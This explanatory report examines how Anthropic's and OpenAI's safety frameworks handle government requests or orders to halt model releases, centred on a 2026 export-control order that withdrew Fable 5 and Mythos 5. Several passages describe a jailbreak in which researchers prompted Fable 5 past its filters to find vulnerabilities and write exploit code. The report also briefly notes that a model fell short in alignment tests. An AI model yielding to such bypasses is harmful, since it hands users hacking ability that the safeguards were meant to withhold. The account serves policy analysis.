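# How AI companies' safety frameworks handle government requests to delay or pause a model's deployment

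## Safety frameworks, model releases and the governments that may ask for a halt

In June 2026, two American AI companies had to decide what to do when the government wanted to halt or limit a model they had released or were about to release. The US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which in effect forced both off the market. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the government pushed OpenAI later that month to begin the release of GPT-5.6 with a small group of approved customers.

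Both companies had published policies on when they would hold a model back, written mainly for dangers they identify on their own. A government's call for a halt differs because the company may not have seen the evidence, may disagree with it, and may or may not have a legal duty to obey. The halt can be a delay, a limit on who gets access, a pause, or the withdrawal of a model that people already use.

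### What a safety framework is and where the practice came from

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it assesses severe risks from its models and then decides whether to train or deploy them. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. These risks include help with making biological weapons, major cyberattacks, and AI systems that automate AI research.

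METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) describes a mechanism that most frameworks share, with excerpts from each. (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and it introduced the idea of such policies in 2023.) The company defines a threshold, which is a capability that would be dangerous, and tests its models for it. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must put stronger safeguards in place before going further. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it can meaningfully help a novice with basic technical training create a known biological threat. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. At the next threshold, "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

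Anthropic (2023) released the first of these policies in September 2023. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) records that the government encouraged companies to publish their safety policies before the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain was about to host. OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework by the end of the year. In May 2024, at a second summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists them, and four more joined later. Each signatory agreed to publish a framework and, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its own thresholds.

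Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced by AGORA, the government of the country where a company is headquartered can contribute to the thresholds and the testing, and can receive details too sensitive to publish. The text does not cover what a company does if that government asks it to hold a model back.

By December 2025, twelve companies had published a framework. Eight of the twenty Seoul signatories had not published one for severe risks, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Mistral AI and Zhipu AI among them. Nine of the twelve frameworks included conditions under which the company would halt a deployment, but these are probably of limited use in predicting what a company would do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored all twelve and found commitments so vague that outsiders could hardly tell what a company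 would decide or whether it had kept them. A company that copied the best practice of every peer would have scored 54%, three times the median.

In February 2026 Anthropic, whose framework is the oldest, dropped its commitment to pause development and deployment when it could not put the required safeguards in place. It argued mainly that if one careful company stops while others carry on, the careful one falls behind and the risk remains. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, accept that this problem is real and point out that the old commitment had an escape clause if competitors lacked similar safeguards. They still worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use it as an excuse. In April Anthropic added a clarification that it remains free to pause whenever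 it sees fit, which is much weaker than a commitment to pause.

The same argument applies to halts that come from outside a company. A government can in principle stop every competitor at once, which no single company can do. If it stops only one company, it recreates the problem Anthropic described.

Legislators were making safety frameworks compulsory while companies were loosening or rewriting their promises. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations if they and their affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous year (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. According to *Trust but Verify*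 (Ziosi and co-authors, 2026), the state lets companies design their own risk management because they hold most of the technical expertise, and then checks what they report.

New York's RAISE Act will impose a similar duty from 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). Illinois has also enacted a law built around safety frameworks, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares it with the other two laws. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by September 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*, 2026). In the European Union, the code of practice under the AI Act calls for much the same kind of document.

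One result is that the big developers now keep a compliance framework separate from their main safety framework. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how it meets the Californian and European rules, and described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation, with internal practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. It matters where a company writes down a promise about halts, because the duty to comply presumably attaches to the document it publishes to satisfy the statute. A promise that appears only in the other document may be voluntary.

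### The stages of a release, and what a halt costs at each

A new model normally starts in internal use, where staff work with it and test it, and outside evaluators may get access. SB 53 does not count this as deployment. It defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, and exempts access given mainly for evaluation. A halt at this stage takes nothing away from customers, but the company loses time against its competitors. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes laboratories racing one another and increasingly capable Chinese open-source models.

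The next stage may be a limited release, in which a few chosen partners get the model first. The Information reported that Anthropic did this with an earlier version of Mythos in April 2026, and Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 went first to about 20 companies. A halt at this stage usually means that no more partners get access. If existing partners must lose access too, the company can at least warn each of them. Everyone else has to wait but loses no access they already had.

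Once a model is generally released, any customer can use it, and a halt means withdrawing it, which is the most disruptive kind of halt. When the June order came, Anthropic had to "abruptly disable" both models for all its customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. It described the recalled product as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Customers who had built software on Fable 5 had to find a substitute at once, though Anthropic's other models stayed available. Withdrawal is impossible if the developer has published the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it up), because anyone with a copy can keep running it.

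Evidence that would justify a halt arrives late, which makes it hard for governments to step in early, when a halt would cause little disruption. In the weeks before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic, the US government, a British government institute and several private firms spent thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards. The order still came after the launch, and Anthropic understood that the reason was a newly reported jailbreak.

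A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, and many also run separate filters over the questions and answers. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, such as help with one kind of software flaw, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class, such as a wide range of hacking skills. Anthropic reported that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. It also suspected that no developer can currently build a model that resists every jailbreak, and expected that someone would eventually find universal ones. If that is right, a government cannot tell a dangerous model from an ordinary one just by learning that a jailbreak exists. It would also need to know how much the jailbreak unlocks and whether people can get the same help from models already on the market.

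### The government bodies

Two of the US bodies that matter most are in the Commerce Department, and they do very different work. One of them, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), runs export controls, the rules on which goods, software and technology need a licence before they go to a foreign country or a foreign person. BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, and breaking its rules is an offence. The rules can also cover foreign persons inside the United States. The June directive to Anthropic extended to foreign nationals in the country, including Anthropic's own employees.

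The department's other relevant body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI examines advanced models, by agreement with their developers, for risks to national security, such as their usefulness for cyberattacks or for making biological and chemical weapons. In May 2026 NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before deployment, and CAISI also tested GPT-5.6. By October the centre had a new name, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its tasks as voluntary agreements, evaluations, guidelines and coordination with other agencies, but does not list a power to block a release.

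The request to OpenAI came from two White House offices. The Office of the National Cyber Director coordinates the government's cybersecurity policy, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy advises the president on science and technology. Neither regulates companies. Their influence comes from their closeness to the president and, increasingly, from their role in the testing. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the heads of the two offices, Sean Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, had been co-managing the testing centre at the commerce secretary's invitation, and that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House to work under them.

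Other departments also take part in the voluntary review that President Trump set up by executive order on 2 June 2026. The law firm A&O Shearman lists Treasury, War and Homeland Security as the review's designers, and the two White House offices and Commerce as consultants. A developer can submit a model for evaluation, and if the government designates it a "covered frontier model", the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The division of labour was still changing in the autumn, when Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). The states may add bodies of their own. In November, California's governor proposed giving the state emergency power to shut down AI systems (Rubio-Licht, *Newsom pitches California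 AI rules as US template*, 2026).

Two institutions outside the United States come up repeatedly. The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) researches and tests models but has no regulatory powers. It tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

### From a company's own decision to a binding order

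Government attempts to halt a model's release differ most in how free the company is to refuse. That freedom can be divided into four levels, which an invented company, Harrow, can illustrate. Harrow plans to put its model H-4 on general release in ten days.

1. **The company's own decision.** Harrow's testers discover that H-4 can guide a novice through most of the work of making a known toxin. Harrow's safety framework rules out release at that level without better filters, so the chief executive postpones the launch by six weeks. No official has asked for anything.
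2. **An informal request.** An official at the science ministry telephones. The ministry's experts would like three more weeks with H-4, and would Harrow mind waiting? The official mentions no consequence, and Harrow can launch on the planned day if it prefers.
3. **A request backed by a threat.** The official calls again and remarks that the government will be reviewing its contracts with Harrow this month, and that an early launch would not help. Harrow still has no legal duty to wait, but now it has a price to weigh.
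4. **A binding order.** A letter arrives that cites a statute, names H-4 and forbids Harrow to offer it from midnight. If Harrow launches anyway it breaks the law. It can obey and go to court, but H-4 stays off the market unless a judge or the ministry lifts the order.

The second and third steps are requests, since neither binds the company on its own, and only the fourth is an order. The steps are ranked by how strongly they compel the company, not by how much they restrict it. Harrow's voluntary delay could last a year, while an order might affect a few users for a day.

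The line between the second step and the third is the hardest to draw in real cases, because a threat can be unspoken. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its limited release of GPT-5.6 as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation, and a White House official told Axios that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". Yet OpenAI agreed to the limits in the same month in which the government had forced a rival's models off the market, and it made clear that this was not how it preferred to release a model. A company in that position can reasonably wonder what would happen if it refused, even if every official it speaks to is polite.

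A government order to delay or pause a deployment normally comes from a named authority under a named law, which gives the company something to challenge. A request may be just a phone call. The company can decline it, but if it complies, there may be no written decision for a court to review, and the public may never learn that anyone asked.

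## What the published frameworks say about a halt the company did not choose

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies that faced government halts in June 2026, have published detailed rules on when they will hold back a model. But neither Anthropic's main policy nor OpenAI's compliance framework has a clause on how the company responds if a government requests or orders a halt.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July and appears to be the newest. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* dates from May. OpenAI refers readers to an appendix of its Preparedness Framework for details of how it decides on deployments. Those details may change, because OpenAI announced a rewrite of that document on 18 August.

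A halt from outside raises six practical questions. The table gives the nearest thing to an answer in each text.

| Question | Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026 | OpenAI: Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may stop a release? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who make "the ultimate determination" | No named person. A model above the acceptable risk level "is not deployed" without further safeguards |
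| Is there any mention of a government request for a halt? | No. Anthropic deals with legal duties beyond the policy in "separate documents" | No. OpenAI may learn of an incident through "notification from regulators or the press" |
| Who inside receives it? | No named recipient. The officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation" | No named recipient. The incident plan covers "notifying appropriate internal teams" |
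| Is there a deadline? | None for a reply. Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis of an unusually risky internal model | None for a reply. Incident reports go to authorities "within the required deadlines" |
| Is there a way to contest it? | No procedure | No procedure |
| Will the public hear of it? | No promise. Anthropic may cut passages to comply with "national security restrictions" | No promise. OpenAI reports some incidents to "appropriate authorities" |

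Most of the quoted phrases were written for situations other than a halt the company did not choose. The lack of a deadline is notable because both companies set themselves precise deadlines elsewhere. Anthropic, for example, reported in 2024 that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late.

### The first update after the June order

Version 3.4 was Anthropic's first chance to fill the gap, since it took effect a week after the government lifted its export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. None of the five changes in its changelog deals with a government halt. Anthropic reworded its threshold for models that automate AI research and set a cut-off date for the facts in its Risk Reports, the regular public assessments of how dangerous its models are. It narrowed the group that must see these reports in full from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees, and it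 allowed several outside reviewers to split an uncut report between them. It also promised to disclose when it has cut something from the public version, which could affect what people learn about a government halt.

A week is a short time to write rules for a new problem, and the board must approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with a say over who sits on the board. But Anthropic can revise the policy quickly. After it rewrote the policy on 24 February, readers pointed out two unclear passages, and it had clarified both by 2 April. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on recent changes to the policy, with headings on thresholds, coverage dates, redactions and governance, but none on government halts. By December, lack of time was no longer a good explanation for the absence of rules on such halts.

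OpenAI also has a review of its governance framework coming up, since it must reassess the framework at least once every 12 months. The factors it lists include changes in regulatory guidance and incidents that affect the industry, and the events of June seem to qualify as both.

### Who can stop a release

At Anthropic, specialists draft a Risk Report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and what it means for deployment. They tell the board and the trust afterwards. The board and the trust must approve the report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on comparing its models' risks with those that other companies' models pose anyway.

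A government official's request would presumably go to the chief executive and the officer, since they make the decision the official wants to change. The policy does not specify how much weight they should give the official's view.

Anthropic's own promises to pause are in an appendix, and they depend on what competitors do. The strongest apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or whose use in research has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument,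 it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. If a competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could afford to copy, Anthropic promises only to make a significant effort to match it, not necessarily to delay anything.

None of these promises takes effect when a government finds a model dangerous or when a halt binds every competitor, even though such a halt would remove the fear of falling behind that led Anthropic to make its promises conditional. In cases the promises don't cover, Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer, which leaves it free to accept or refuse a government's request.

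Officials may also worry about a danger for which the policy has no threshold. Anthropic's table of dangerous capabilities covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. It has no row for cyberattacks, one of the main things CAISI tests for. If officials asked Anthropic to hold back a model because it was too good at hacking, the company would have no threshold in its own policy for when hacking ability requires stronger safeguards.

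OpenAI's framework would be more useful here because it sorts hacking ability into three tiers, so the company and the officials could at least argue about which tier a model belongs in. A model reaches the top tier if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

The OpenAI framework is vaguer about who decides. But before a deployment, OpenAI writes down why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might no longer hold. A government's warning would probably fit more easily here than anywhere else in either document. OpenAI's examples of such conditions are further training that changes a model's abilities, new uses that raise the risk, and serious incidents. They don't include a government's warning, though the warning might well be about one of them.

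### Where a government's warning would arrive

Officials could trigger OpenAI's procedure for safety incidents, because the company may learn of a possible incident from a regulator, as well as from automated monitoring, employee reports and user complaints. Staff then follow an internal plan to assess whether the event counts as a safety incident, decide how severe it is and tell the right teams. Response teams contain the problem if necessary and look for its cause, and the company determines whether it must report the incident to any authority.

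Suppose Harrow, the invented company from the earlier example, has the same plan, and the science ministry calls to ask for three more weeks with H-4. If the official describes a specific jailbreak, Harrow's staff can try to reproduce it, rate its severity and fix it, but if the official gives no reason, they have nothing to assess. In either case the call is information for the company to weigh, with the same standing as a newspaper article. The White House offices that made the request to OpenAI don't regulate companies, so their call might not count as notice from a regulator, though OpenAI's list of channels isn't exhaustive.

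It may also matter which part of OpenAI a government contacts. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law, while OpenAI Ireland Limited, whose directors oversee the risks for European purposes, is responsible for the European code of practice. A request for a halt from the EU would therefore presumably go to the Irish company, and one from the US government to the American company. The framework has no procedure for passing such a request on to whoever decides on deployments.

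In October 2024, Anthropic described a plan, which it called non-binding, for responding to a new jailbreak. It would start to patch the safeguards, adjust the model's instructions if a patch wasn't ready, and pass difficult cases to human reviewers. All of these steps keep the model in service. A government that learns of the same jailbreak may want the model withdrawn until the patch is ready, and the plan has no step for settling that disagreement.

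Elsewhere, Anthropic's policy treats officials mostly as people to inform and persuade. The company commits to sharing recommendations on novel chemical and biological threats with policymakers and, in some cases, to reporting how it has encouraged regulation. It also argues that third parties should eventually judge whether each developer's case for safety is adequate, possibly under national law. The policy doesn't describe what Anthropic would do if a government found one of the company's cases inadequate before then.

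Where legal requirements exceed or differ from the policy, Anthropic will "address them through separate documents", because it wants to keep the policy focused on the worst risks. If it has written down how it handles a government halt, the procedure is more likely to be in its separate compliance framework than in the policy. This works for an order, which creates a legal duty, but a request creates none, so both documents could omit it.

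Companies also make promises directly to the government. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI firms signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

### What the public would learn

Anthropic's closest rule on disclosure covers cuts to its Risk Reports. The company may remove material to comply with the law, such as export controls and national security restrictions. It may also remove trade secrets, personal information and details that could help someone cause harm. Since July it has had to disclose that each cut exists. It also aims to give a brief reason, but warns that this will often be "very high-level".

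If a government ordered a halt and forbade Anthropic to explain why, the company's policy would allow the order to stay secret from the public. The policy doesn't clearly oblige Anthropic to discuss the halt in its next Risk Report, and because the reports come out every three to six months, the next one may be months away. If the report does discuss the halt, Anthropic can remove the passage from the public version but has to reveal that it removed something. At least 200 employees would see the full version. Outside reviewers, when Anthropic uses them, also see nearly everything, but the company can withhold whatever the law forbids it to share with them, and they are not allowed to reveal national security matters. Anthropic published a statement as soon as the June order came, but its policy didn't require that.

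OpenAI's incident-reporting rules mainly require the company to inform the authorities, which does little for the public when the authorities themselves asked for the halt.

### Halts that companies chose

The frameworks work better when a company decides to halt on its own. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI set the standard, judged the results and made the decision itself. It had also paused a training run in August.

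Anthropic acted at an earlier stage. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. News reports disagreed on what had stopped. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported a pause in the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) described a delay to pretraining, as did the other detailed accounts. Delaying pretraining should push back the eventual release, but existing customers keep the models they already use.

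Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), a repost of a TechCrunch report, lists planned work that includes fixing vulnerabilities, setting up highly restricted computing clusters, cleaning training data and replacing outside software with the company's own. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work. It may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). These are loose conditions for lifting the delay, and Anthropic seems to be the only judge of whether it has met them.

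The company could also limit the damage to itself. It continued smaller research projects, which Amodei expects to make up "some (but far from all) of the delay". Its shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Amodei still called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company under a government order can't choose when the halt starts or ends.

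Anthropic's policy doesn't seem to have required this delay. Amodei described it as proactive and said no security incident had prompted it. The company's general freedom to pause is enough to allow it. This makes halts harder to predict from frameworks, because Anthropic's most prominent voluntary halt apparently had little to do with the specific promises in its policy.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic will, as an experiment, wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it in research on making later models more capable. He proposed that legislation set a wait of 60 to 90 days. He acknowledged the difference, which is probably due largely to competition.

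### Why the frameworks leave government halts out

Neither document gives a reason for the omission, so any explanation has to be an inference. Perhaps the companies think the law already settles the matter, since a company has to obey a binding order whatever its framework contains. That would be a fair reason to leave out a promise to obey, but not to leave out practical steps such as who checks that the order is valid and who warns the customers. It also doesn't explain why the documents don't cover requests, which the law leaves the company free to accept or refuse. OpenAI's governance framework would be a natural place to describe what happens when an order arrives, because OpenAI wrote it to explain how it fulfils its legal duties.

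More likely, the companies see a framework as a record of their own judgement about risk. Both documents fit this view, and under both an outside warning is just one more piece of evidence. Anthropic comes close to saying this when it declines to expand its policy "to address every obligation we face".

Anthropic decides for itself whether the evidence about competitors is strong enough, so the judgement stays inside the company even though its promises to pause depend on those competitors. This account explains well why the gap existed before June 2026, but less well why it remains now that both companies know a halt can come from outside.

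Harrow may also have a more calculating motive for keeping quiet, since a promise would invite pressure. If it promised to wait three weeks whenever a ministry asked, any official could delay any of its models with a phone call, and a rival with friends in the ministry might get an official to do so.

There is no direct evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI reasoned this way, and Amodei's public position counts somewhat against it. He has proposed a law that would let government agencies block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. He would be unlikely to propose this if he simply wanted to keep officials out of release decisions. He may still dislike informal requests to one company but welcome a published rule that binds all companies.

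In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers stop at signs of trouble, either by choice or because they have to. Anthropic's policy covers cases where the company is willing to stop. The company leaves most legal requirements to other documents.

The worry about pressure also applies mainly to a promise to comply. A company could commit to a way of handling requests, such as answering only written ones, without promising to agree to any. That would make a casual request by phone easier to turn down. Silence didn't prevent pressure either. The White House pushed OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 only about a month after the company published its governance framework.

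## A binding order: the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had no published procedure for a government halt when it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later it received an order that led it to withdraw both models from every customer. The order was fully in force for two weeks and ended after 18 days.

### From release to withdrawal

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. As Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so the company gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5, the version for everyone else, had filters meant to block dangerous hacking requests. A broad enough way around those filters could give any customer the abilities Anthropic had reserved for its partners.

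Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, raised the alarm on Thursday evening by giving officials a report on how its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called the administration. *Politico*'s *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reported that Amazon was answering a request for feedback, and that officials checked its findings with the National Security Agency.

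On Friday morning Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and the White House chief of staff met to discuss a response. According to the Anthropic side, the government called at about 1 pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Amodei spoke with officials in three calls. He argued that the bypass was narrow and asked for more time and information, but didn't agree to withdraw either model. Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

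The order arrived at 5:21 pm, and by about 10 pm users had lost access to Fable 5. The government had moved from a request to a binding order in less than five hours. In between, it had made an explicit threat. Anthropic's source told Axios that some of the talks took place after officials had warned that export controls were coming.

### How an is-informed letter works

The order was an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. BIS uses these letters to impose a licence requirement on a single company, often for an item that the general rules don't yet cover. In 2022, for instance, BIS wrote to chip companies before it published broad new limits on exports to China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023).

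The procedure has five steps:

1. BIS decides that a certain kind of export is too risky and writes to the company in confidence. It doesn't have to publish a draft rule or invite comments.
2. The company needs a licence from the moment the letter takes effect, which for Anthropic was immediately. Exporting without one can bring criminal and civil penalties.
3. If the company wants to continue, it applies through BIS's online portal and refers to the letter in its application.
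4. The State, Defense and Energy departments review the application along with BIS. Under one of the rules that Lutnick cited, they start from a presumption that the answer is no.
5. The requirement lasts until BIS sends another letter that changes or withdraws it. HealSecurity's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that the letter to Anthropic contained this rule.

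BIS also has milder letters. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Issues Best Practices Guidance for Mitigating Export Diversion Risk* (2024) describes the Project Guardian request, which asks a company to look out for a particular buyer or for inquiries about a particular product. It is not an order, but BIS may hold it against a careless company in a later enforcement case, and gives credit for cooperation. Export control practice therefore already has a written request with known consequences. Anthropic instead got telephone calls, followed by the strongest letter BIS has. A Project Guardian request would have needed adapting for Fable 5, because these letters deal with suspicious customers, not product flaws.

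The order restricted access for foreign nationals, but Americans lost access too. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter, in which Lutnick required a licence before Anthropic provided either model to any destination worldwide or to any "foreign person" wherever located. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Giving controlled technology to such a person inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to their home country.

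Blocking foreign internet addresses would therefore not have been enough, because the company also could not serve foreign nationals inside the United States, such as an engineer on a work visa in California. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and any answer to a foreign national could have been an offence. With advance notice, it might have kept the models running for customers it could vet.

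### Two accounts of the same afternoon

David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, published the government's version on X the next day. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* summarises his post. Unnamed officials gave a similar account in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, where a source close to Anthropic contradicted them. Anthropic published its version in a statement on the evening of the order.

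| Point in dispute | Sacks and administration officials | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| What did the government ask for? | That Anthropic fix the bypass or withdraw the model | That Anthropic take the models down within 90 minutes |
| Did Anthropic refuse? | Yes. Amodei would do neither | It never refused to fix a problem, and officials gave it no details in the first call |
| What was the evidence? | A jailbreak that a trusted partner of both sides had found | Only "verbal evidence" from the government of a possible narrow jailbreak |
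| How serious was the bypass? | It opened up the hacking abilities of Mythos 5 | It exposed a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find |

Both sides agree that, before sending the letter, officials wanted the model withdrawn and Amodei didn't promise to withdraw it. He asked for more information, which fits his side's complaint that it had been told very little. They disagree more sharply about the tone. A senior White House official told *Politico* that the controls came "after begging them for hours to work with us", and a person close to Anthropic replied that there had been only a deadline. Most of these sources are anonymous and all have an interest in the story, so it is hard to tell whether Anthropic dismissed a fair warning or declined to act on one it couldn't check.

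The evidence on how serious the bypass was is better, and it mostly favours Anthropic. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw, a detail Anthropic left out of its first statement. Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report with Amazon and the government and found that weaker models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code.

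Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, reached a similar view after Anthropic shared Amazon's report with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the research, because the researchers had asked the kind of question that people defending software normally ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

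However, Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and it covers only what the researchers obtained from the model. It doesn't rule out that a more determined attacker could have gotten further with a similar method. Officials may have had that possibility in mind, but Lutnick's letter gave no testable reason for the restrictions.

### The legal grounds

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) analyses the two provisions Lutnick cited. One, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (as numbered in the U.S. Code), lets the commerce secretary control emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. It expressly allows interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export", so Congress clearly expected the department to use letters.

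But this power covers only technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". That subsection sets up an interagency process for identifying such technologies, with public notice and comment. When the secretary decides how strict a control should be, he must also consider which countries already face restrictions and who might use the technology. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the identification process before treating the two models as an emerging technology, and if not, what entitled it to skip that process.

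The same section bars controls on anything described in section 1702(b), a provision of sanctions law that protects "informational materials" such as publications. A customer that sued over the order has argued that this protection covers Fable 5.

The other ground, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, avoids the identification problem. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* lets the bureau write to a single company about any item covered by the regulations, but only if it finds an "unacceptable risk" that the item will serve military intelligence in China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela or a few other countries, such as Iran and North Korea. The rule defines military-intelligence users narrowly, as intelligence or reconnaissance organisations of the armed forces or national guard.

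Lutnick's order was far wider than that. It required a licence worldwide, whatever the customer's country or purpose, so it treated a Canadian accountant the same as a Chinese military hacker. Mayer Brown found no precedent for imposing such a requirement on these grounds.

### Whether access to a model is an export

Both provisions control exports, re-exports and transfers. Much of the order therefore depends on whether letting someone use a model counts as one of these. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Export* defines an export mainly as sending an item out of the United States, or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person within the country. Under BIS's *Release*, a release requires an inspection or exchange that reveals the technology or source code.

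A Fable 5 user types a question and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights, which stay on Anthropic's servers, or the code that runs them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* therefore considers it "a considerable stretch" to call this access a release. If the essay is right, Commerce had no authority to cut off ordinary foreign users in the United States.

BIS had taken the same view of other online software for years. In 2009 it decided that export rules don't cover the service of providing computing power over a network. BIS (2014) considered online shops whose customers run programs in the cloud without downloading them. It concluded that such access doesn't export the software to the user (DeButts, 2014). Mayer Brown notes that companies across the industry have relied on these opinions, which were still on the BIS website when the order came.

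Congress has also been considering whether to close this gap. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. The bill would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

### The best case for the government

The objection applies to only part of the order. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) separates three things that Commerce might want to control: a model's weights, its answers, and access to it. The weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself, and foreign employees who handle them could be receiving a deemed export. This supports restrictions inside Anthropic, although such restrictions could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

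The government can also argue that some answers are themselves exports. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, such as some tools for cyberattacks. If a model gives someone abroad instructions for building such a tool, those instructions may be controlled technology. This argument doesn't depend on whether the user sees the weights.

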